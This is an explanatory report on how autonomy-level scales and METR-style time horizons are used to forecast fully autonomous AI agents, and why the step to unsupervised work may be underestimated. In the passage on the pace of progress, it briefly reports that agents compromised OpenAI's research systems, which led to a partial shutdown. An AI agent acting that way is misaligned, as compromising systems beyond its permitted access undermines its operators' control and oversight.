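# Why autonomy levels can mislead forecasts of fully autonomous AI agents

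## What are autonomy levels, and how do they become forecasts?

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that ranks machines by how much they can do without a person. Engineers and companies have made such scales for cars, AI systems that do research, and software agents. Software agents are programs that use an AI model to finish tasks by taking actions, such as running code or filling in web forms. Most of the scales start with a tool that assists a person and end with a system that works without one. A capability ladder is an ordered list of named levels like these.

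People use capability ladders to describe products, write regulations, and make forecasts. If systems climbed the first three rungs in a few years, it is natural to estimate from that pace when they will reach the top. But the last rungs may take far more work than the early ones. In that case, the estimate would leave out most of the work and give too early a date.

### The ladders

The best-known autonomy scale is for driving. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued it in 2014, and the version in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 0, the human does everything. Level 1 adds a single automated aid, and level 2 combines several while the driver stays engaged. A level 3 system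 handles all of the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system needs no human intervention under specific conditions, and a level 5 system needs none under any conditions.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in their operating domain, the stated conditions and tasks in which a system's makers intend it to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples freeway traffic jams, or one particular neighborhood in good weather. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, notes that the domain is unlimited at level 5. A driverless taxi that serves a single city is therefore at level 4, however well it drives.

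The driving levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving. SAE International assigns these roles according to the system's design, "not necessarily to the actual performance" of either. A driver who stops watching the road at level 1 still has the role of driver. Likewise, a level 4 label doesn't indicate how often a system crashes. The boundaries between levels also weren't obvious from the start. Seven years after the first edition, SAE International (2021) listed a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 first among its revisions.

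*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) cites the driving levels as a precedent for its own levels of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Its main scale compares a system with adults who have the skill in question. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than all of them. A general system gets a rating only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "Emerging".

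They drew up a separate scale for autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, because greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users decide how much autonomy to use. A later framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), offers a taxonomy of cognitive abilities instead of levels, to give measurements of progress a stronger empirical basis.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made OpenAI's scale public in July 2024. Its five levels, listed in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), are chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person does; agents, which take actions as well as answer; innovators, which help to invent things; and organizations, which do the work of a whole company or institution. According to Quartz, an "agent" in this sense can act on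 a user's behalf for several days. At the time, OpenAI's leaders placed their own systems at level 1, on the verge of level 2.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what is left for the user to do. It describes one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries and summarizes pages on demand. When the user is an approver, it plans and does the research itself and stops only for things like a password or a sign-off. When the user is an observer, it delivers the finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. The agent's ability is the same at every level, so autonomy, on this account, is a design decision. A company could quickly raise an agent's level by deleting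 an approval step, but that would not show that the agent does good work without one.

| Level | Driving automation | AGI performance (DeepMind) | AI's role (DeepMind) | OpenAI's stages | User's role (Washington) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No AI | No AI | – | – |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Emerging | Tool | Chatbots | Operator |
| 2 | Partial | Competent | Consultant | Reasoners | Collaborator |
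| 3 | Conditional | Expert | Collaborator | Agents | Consultant |
| 4 | High | Exceptional | Expert | Innovators | Approver |
| 5 | Full | Superhuman | Agent | Organizations | Observer |

Entries in the same row of the table are not equivalent. An "agent" is at level 3 for OpenAI but level 5 on DeepMind's autonomy scale, and "consultant" refers to the machine in one column and the person in another. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. They note that OpenAI's definition stresses independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic's stresses a model's control over its own process.

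### Full autonomy, and the measures of distance to it

The top levels also differ. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent that gives the user no way to get involved, whereas the one Morris and colleagues describe still consults a human when appropriate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted the driving levels to AI agents, define the top level as performing "all tasks without oversight or control", and they do not consider it a desirable goal unless developers have contained, aligned and limited the system.

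In the strict sense that matters for forecasts, a system is fully autonomous if it does the whole range of tasks being considered, in any circumstances that arise, with no person watching, approving or standing by. An agent that works alone on only one chosen kind of task doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't cover the whole range. A driverless car doesn't meet it either if its operator keeps staff on call to help it remotely, because those people are standing by.

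Work is supervised when a person checks it before it takes effect, and unsupervised when nobody does. An agent that drafts a code change for an engineer to approve is doing supervised work. If it installs the same change without that approval, the work is unsupervised.

Reliability is how consistently, predictably and safely a system performs, as distinct from its average success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The first always fails on the same recognizable kind of task, and the second fails at random. A manager can give the tasks the first agent fails on to someone else, but has to check everything the second agent does.

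Engineers count high success rates in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Over a thousand tasks, those rates mean 100, 10, and 1 failures.

Unlike an autonomy level, the time horizon, now a common measure for AI agents, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double as new models are released. A rapidly growing 50% time horizon shows that agents can complete longer tasks, but an agent that fails at half of those tasks is still far from being able to work unchecked.

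### How a ladder turns into a date

OpenAI is the clearest current example. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked when AGI would arrive. He called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to reach an intermediate stage, doing research at the level of an intern, by September 2026. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the later stage to mean handling entire research projects autonomously. Altman presented the dates as goals that the company might well miss.

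On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the intern goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

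These figures are consistent with OpenAI's announcement, since an intern needs direction by definition, but they matter to anyone who uses the announcement to judge the speed of progress. OpenAI now describes even the automated researcher, its goal for March 2028, as working "under human supervision". The company could therefore meet that goal in full without reaching full autonomy. Even if the intern arrived on schedule and the researcher does too, a system that needs no people might not follow soon after.

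Any projection of this kind, for cars or for AI, depends on four premises:

1. The levels are in a true order, so that a system at a higher level is further along.
2. The steps between levels need similar amounts of effort.
3. The pace of the work continues.
4. The top level is more of the same, not a different kind of task.

The assumption that the levels are ordered looks like the safest of these, but it already has problems. Feng and colleagues observe that a less capable agent can run with high autonomy if its tasks are simple and well scoped. Morris and colleagues expect general systems to be uneven, with a level 1 system performing at level 2 or 3 on some tasks. OpenAI's own figures range from 79% on one kind of work to 25% on another, which is hard to summarize as a single level. Evidence that different people would assign the same level to the same system would help.

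Assuming that each level takes similar effort to reach is a stronger assumption than the even numbering from 0 to 5 makes it look, because nobody measured the distance between levels. Morris and colleagues warn that the rate of progression "may be nonlinear", though their example is of progress speeding up once systems can learn new skills. The most direct evidence on this assumption comes from the arithmetic of small error rates, the labor of finding rare failures, and the history of driverless cars, which took many years to get from impressive demonstrations to service without a driver.

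The pace could change in either direction. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. That could speed up the remaining work. But the company expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. In July it also temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has since called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Trends in time horizons and the record of past forecasts are the main evidence on whether a measured pace tends to hold.

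Removing the person gives the system an additional job, so the top autonomy level is more than an extension of the levels below it. In its driving standard, SAE International (2016) treats driving and fallback (bringing the car to safety when something goes wrong) as distinct functions, and notes that a system able to do one may not be able to do the other. A level 3 system may do all of the driving in its operating domain and still be unable to handle every emergency there. When it can't, it alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At level 4 the system has to perform the fallback itself. For software agents, the additional job is the reviewer's work of noticing that something is wrong, judging whether it matters, and stopping in time. The size of that job depends on whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable, how far their test results carry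 over to real work, and what employers, insurers and regulators require before they let anyone stop checking.

### Effort and time

This report tests the claim that people systematically underestimate the remaining effort when they project full autonomy from how quickly systems reached the lower levels. "Systematically" means that most of the errors are underestimates, so a few famous misses would not be enough to support the claim. "Effort" covers all the work between the present system and the top level: engineering, data, computing, testing, and gathering enough evidence to justify letting the system run unsupervised.

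The claim is about effort, but most forecasts give dates, and the date depends on the pace of development as well as the effort required. Suppose a forecaster thinks that four units of work remain and that developers complete one unit a year, so the forecast is four years. If twelve units actually remain, the forecaster has missed two thirds of the work. At a steady pace, the job takes twelve years, and the forecast is eight years too early. If developers instead double their output every year, they complete one unit in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and finish the remaining five during the fourth year. The system then arrives a few months earlier than forecast, even though the forecaster underestimated the work by the same amount.

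This is why recent experience with AI does not settle the question by itself. Forecasts of AI capability have lately been too slow more often than too fast. If the steps turned out to be easier than people thought, that record is evidence against the claim about effort. If developers instead got through more work per year, the claim could still be true, and the record weakens only the conclusion that full autonomy must be far off.

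## Are the steps between levels equal, and could anyone tell?

A forecaster who uses autonomy levels to predict a date has to treat the gaps between level numbers as measured distances, and most numbered scales don't allow that. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. On an ordinal scale, they give an order but not the size of the gaps, so a runner who came second may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the one who came third. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one weight or sum of money is twice another.

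Renumbering a scale shows whether its numbers give only an order or also the size of the steps. SAE International could have numbered its driving levels 1, 2, 3, 40 and 900 without changing their definitions or order. Renumbering a thermometer that way would make its readings useless for comparing temperature differences, because an interval scale allows only a change of zero and unit, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

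The number of levels is also a choice made by whoever writes the scale. In 2013 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published a scale whose top level, 4, covered any car that did all the safety-critical driving without oversight. A year later SAE International split that level in two, according to whether there were limits on the conditions in which the car could drive itself. A forecaster who allowed two years per level would have had to move the predicted date for the top level back by two years, although no car had changed.

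### Three spacings, one set of dates

Suppose systems reach level 1 in 2022, level 2 in 2024 and level 3 in 2026, and that getting from level 1 to level 2 takes one unit of effort. The table shows when level 5 would arrive under three assumptions about the later steps, if the pace of work stays the same as in 2024–2026.

| Assumption | Effort of the four steps | Latest pace (units a year) | Effort left | Level 5 |
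|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2030 |
| Each step takes twice the last | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 12 | 2038 |
| Each step takes half the last | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2027 |

All three rows fit the observed dates exactly, yet their forecasts differ by more than a decade. More careful dating wouldn't help, because the dates depend only on effort divided by pace. Any sequence of efforts will fit them if the forecaster picks matching paces.

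Records of the work would help somewhat. If developers' total spending on staff, computing and testing doubled from the first two years to the next two, and spending is a fair measure of effort, then the second row is right about the past steps. It could still be wrong about future steps, and it gives 2038 only if the pace of work stops rising. If the pace keeps doubling every two years, level 5 arrives in 2030, the same date as with equal steps.

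### Could a better scale replace the levels?

The obvious remedy is to measure capability instead of ranking it. The most ambitious attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its usual form the equation is

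$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With $\alpha_b$ set to 1, a model that scores 27% has a capability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to it, and a model that scores 88% has a capability two units above it.

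In August 2026, Gregory Lewis criticized this and every other such measure in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that the gap from 50% to 88% counts as exactly twice the gap from 27% to 50% only because of the shape of the curve, which the modelers chose. The data barely constrain that choice. Lewis points out that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a clipped straight line, and the two versions explained almost the same share of the variation in scores (0.864 and 0.868).

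Lewis concedes that swapping one curve for another across all benchmarks would not change the broad trend. The more damaging assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should share one. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. People also design new benchmarks to separate current models, so the tests change along with the models. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but researchers also released a wave of mathematics and coding tests that suited such models at that time. Lewis thinks the new tests may explain the acceleration and calls the evidence far from conclusive.

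Unlike autonomy levels, time horizons have real units, but equal numbers of minutes probably don't mean equal amounts of capability. If they did, the move from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, says its scale is linear. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. An early result from the method is hard to reconcile with this claim. According to Lewis, it showed the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had felt that the earlier jump was larger. Either those people misjudged the jumps or the scale's units are uneven, and nobody has an independent measure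 to determine which.

The best reply to Lewis, who uses temperature as his model of a good scale, came from a commenter on his post. The commenter noted that thermometers built on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers set them to agree. Engineers manage anyway by picking the outcome they need to predict, finding a measurement that predicts it, and continuing to check. On this view, an index of AI capability has to forecast something, such as which tasks the next model will complete, but it doesn't have to match an underlying quantity. That seems right, but it gives little support to extrapolating from autonomy levels, because hardly anyone has checked whether they predict anything.

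Lizka Vaintrob takes a middle position in *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* (2026), arguing that most benchmark scores can rank models loosely and mark milestones, but that a model that solves half the problems in a mathematics benchmark isn't halfway to automating mathematics. Vaintrob is less concerned about quantities with natural units, such as time horizons or the time people save by using AI. Lewis prefers money as the least bad option. But good units don't make extrapolation safe. Another commenter, who liked revenue as a measure, remarked that if its trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

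The claim about underestimated effort can still be tested, because people can often rank gaps that they can't measure. In Lewis's example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Testing the claim only requires knowing whether the last steps of a ladder took more work than the early ones, which engineering records can show without any unit of capability.

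### When is a first step really a step?

People suspected that the last part was the longest long before there were numbered levels. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and pioneer of machine translation, held that the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually short, and that the distance from there to doing it correctly is much longer. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes how he came to call the opposite belief "the fallacy of the first step".

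The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger claim in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), arguing that early success is no valid basis for predicting final success, just as climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky. Bar-Hillel's point was about how much further there was to go, whereas Dreyfus doubted that the early steps led to the goal at all. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists Dreyfus's version first among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. Its examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

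Enough time has passed to check some of these cases, including Bar-Hillel's own example of chess. At a conference in October 1967, he planned to argue that a program that plays the first six or seven moves well may not play the rest of the game well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that Richard Greenblatt had written a program as good as a talented player with two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel admitted to the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. Bar-Hillel later played the program at MIT. It made textbook moves within a second or so until move ten, when he chose a move that no expert would have recommended. The program then ran for a minute and a half and made a hopeless blunder.

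Bar-Hillel was right about that program. But thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion with the same basic method, a search through possible continuations, on much faster hardware. So Greenblatt's program had been a real step toward champion-level chess, though it was still far from that level. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, and it took forty. Deep Blue looks like a much smaller step toward general intelligence, because it contributed little to the language models that came later.

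Early translation programs, by contrast, covered very little of the distance to their goal. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the example "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen, and he saw no way to give a computer such knowledge. He was wrong about what was feasible, since language models now handle such sentences routinely. But the successful systems learned from huge amounts of text, whereas the early ones relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. Mitchell describes a similar outcome for the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists and broke down in unfamiliar situations.

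GPT-3 is the case where the skeptics' view has held up worst. The agents that now carry out part of OpenAI's own research descend from it fairly directly. They are larger models of the same general type, trained on more data and then further trained on tasks. So GPT-3 was a step toward those agents, and Dreyfus's 2012 statement that there was no reason to think that AI was making progress, or was even possible, looks plainly mistaken.

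Replying to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) criticized the "Unthinkable Fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible merely because one can't think how to carry it out. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* finds the same error today in skeptics who treat current failures as permanent limits, alongside enthusiasts who assume that current abilities will scale forever.

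Developers kept the same method and added resources in chess and the GPT line, but had to find another method for translation and expert systems. These few famous cases aren't a representative sample, and nobody in 1967 or 2021 could be sure which kind of case they were looking at. Still, Bar-Hillel's modest version of the argument holds up better than Dreyfus's, because chess programs did eventually reach the top level, though it took them far longer after their first success than Simon expected.

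### What a single level mixes together

Most autonomy scales rank systems by several things at once, mainly what a system can do, what people permit it to do, and how wide a range of conditions it covers.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. They compare an agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator to one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous, though the other can do far more.

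In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers give each agent two scores. The capability score runs from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system able to run an entire operation. The permission score runs from A1, where a person is "hands on", to A5, "mind off", where people only set policy. An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can get at most A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

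How much freedom an agent can have depends largely on whether somebody can undo its mistakes. A coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository can have a lot of freedom, because an engineer can restore the old version. Even a very capable agent can't have that much freedom if it sends commands to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

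On a single ladder, a forecaster could mistake a new undo button for technical progress and predict too early a date for reaching the top level. The forecaster could just as easily predict too late a date if a cautious company keeps its agent at A2 while the underlying model improves from C2 to C4, because the ladder would show no change. Mixing the two quantities therefore makes forecasts unreliable, but doesn't by itself bias them toward underestimating the work.

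The ExxonMobil scheme doesn't separate breadth from permission, since the scope of an agent's work widens with each permission level, from a single task to a whole organization. Capability may also be more than one quantity. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three underlying factors in language models' performance, Ilic (2023) found one, and Burnham (2025) at Epoch AI found two.

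With vehicles, most of the confusion comes from differences in the breadth of the domain they operate in. Developers applied the label "level 4" both to low-speed shuttles on dedicated tracks at Heathrow Airport and to Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona. A high level is easy to reach if the domain is narrow enough. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers on board since 1987, and simple automation is enough because nothing unexpected is supposed to be on the line. Level 4 covers every limited domain from a single track to most of a continent, so we can't tell from the label alone how much work remains before level 5.

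SAE International has tried to discourage people from reading its levels as a progression. The 2018 edition of its standard calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", and says they don't indicate "merit, technical sophistication, or order of deployment". Calling them nominal goes a little too far, because a car that can drive anywhere can also drive in one city, so level 5 includes level 4. But a higher level isn't necessarily harder to build. Engineers found to their surprise that level 3 may be harder than level 4, because a level 3 car has to hand control to a person who may have stopped paying attention.

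In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that people often misread autonomy levels as meaning that a vehicle operates at one level at a time and that the levels "represent scaffolds of increasing difficulty". A vehicle may steer itself while a person picks the route and both watch for hazards, and this division of work can change during a trip. The board therefore advised the Pentagon to stop classifying systems by level and instead decide whether the person or the machine should perform each function in a mission.

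## How does a small error rate limit the length of work an agent can do alone?

Autonomy levels don't show how large the step is from supervised to unsupervised work, but error rates give a rough idea. A person who checks an agent's work along the way can usually fix a mistake with one correction. Without those checks, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the agent has to finish the whole task without a fatal error.

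Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that the agent succeeds at each step with probability $p$ regardless of how the others went, and that one failure sinks the task. The chance of finishing is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
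| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails at almost two thirds of 100-step tasks. Each tenfold cut in its error rate per step, such as from 1% to 0.1%, lets it do tasks about ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

### From steps to a half-life

Real tasks don't come in equal, countable steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord worked with task length instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of task length. If that chance is $\lambda$ per minute, the probability of getting through $t$ minutes is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The 50% time horizon, $T_{50}$, is the length at which this equals one half, so $\lambda = \ln 2 / T_{50}$ and

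$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord calls $T_{50}$ the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $q$:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\log_2(1/q)$$

The 80% horizon is thus 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693.

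METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 8.7 hours, 99% of the time on tasks that take 23 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks that take 2.3 minutes.

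### How METR measures a time horizon

The main version of METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically tried each task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

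Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a technical note on the method, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

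A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, and errors are most likely to compound in that kind of work.

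METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its entire suite of 228 tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Extending the fitted curve to 99% doesn't solve the problem, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and failures at one end change it everywhere. METR showed this by replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The best-fitting curve became much steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the record had improved, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 23 minutes above is therefore a prediction of the half-life model that nobody has measured.

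### Predicted and measured 80% horizons

The highest success rate for which METR reports a horizon is 80%, which allows a partial check of the half-life model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), whereas the half-life model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across AI models, while the half-life model predicts about three times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is roughly ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

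Agents seem less dependable on moderately long tasks than Ord's simple model implies. If the best agents of November 2026 had the same four-to-sixfold gap between their 50% and 80% horizons, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would mean 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%, not the 8.7 hours the model predicts. But part of the gap probably comes from METR's choice of curve. For recent AI models, the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be a little under a third of its 50% horizon, close to what Ord's model predicts.

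Statisticians' estimates of the 80% horizons differ by far more than that. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled this variation and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss's model gave around 5 minutes for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42. METR researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had calculated the horizon for a task of typical difficulty. A statistician working with METR used a model of the same general kind as Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Because the estimates differ this much at 80%, a figure for 99% can only be a rough guide.

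### How solid are the levels and the doubling time?

Any one model's horizon is uncertain, even at a 50% success rate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Removing the publicly available tasks from the test cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. The human timings are noisy too. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times behind the new 27-hour figure are mostly estimates, so this noise may matter more there.

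*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, end of November 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to test how much the human timings affect its time horizons. Carrying the uncertainty in those timings through to the final results widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

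The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Their speed would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

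The doubling time has become shorter. Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days (about 6.8 months) in March 2025 and found nearly the same figure, 204 days, for the 80% horizon. Moss got 4.3 months from newer data, and Kinniment and colleagues report about 3.6 months. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but the doubling time is again similar, at 4.8 months.

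Even a well-measured doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress each time. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

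### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

The main objection to the half-life model is that an agent that has already got through several hours of a task may be less likely to fail in the next one. It may have understood the problem by then, or finished the hardest part. A Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times, allows for this with one extra number, $\kappa$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

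With $\kappa = 1$ this is the half-life model, and with $\kappa$ below 1 the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. When Gus Hamilton fitted such curves to METR's data in 2026, $\kappa$ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then changed his mind and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate improves an agent's odds on very long tasks but shortens its high-reliability horizons, because more of the failures come early. The table applies three values of $\kappa$ to a 27-hour horizon.

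| $\kappa$ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on a 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 25% |
| 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 68 seconds | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 2 seconds | 35% |

METR found that the Weibull curve and its own curve predict unseen results about equally well, so the data don't show which is more accurate at the extremes.

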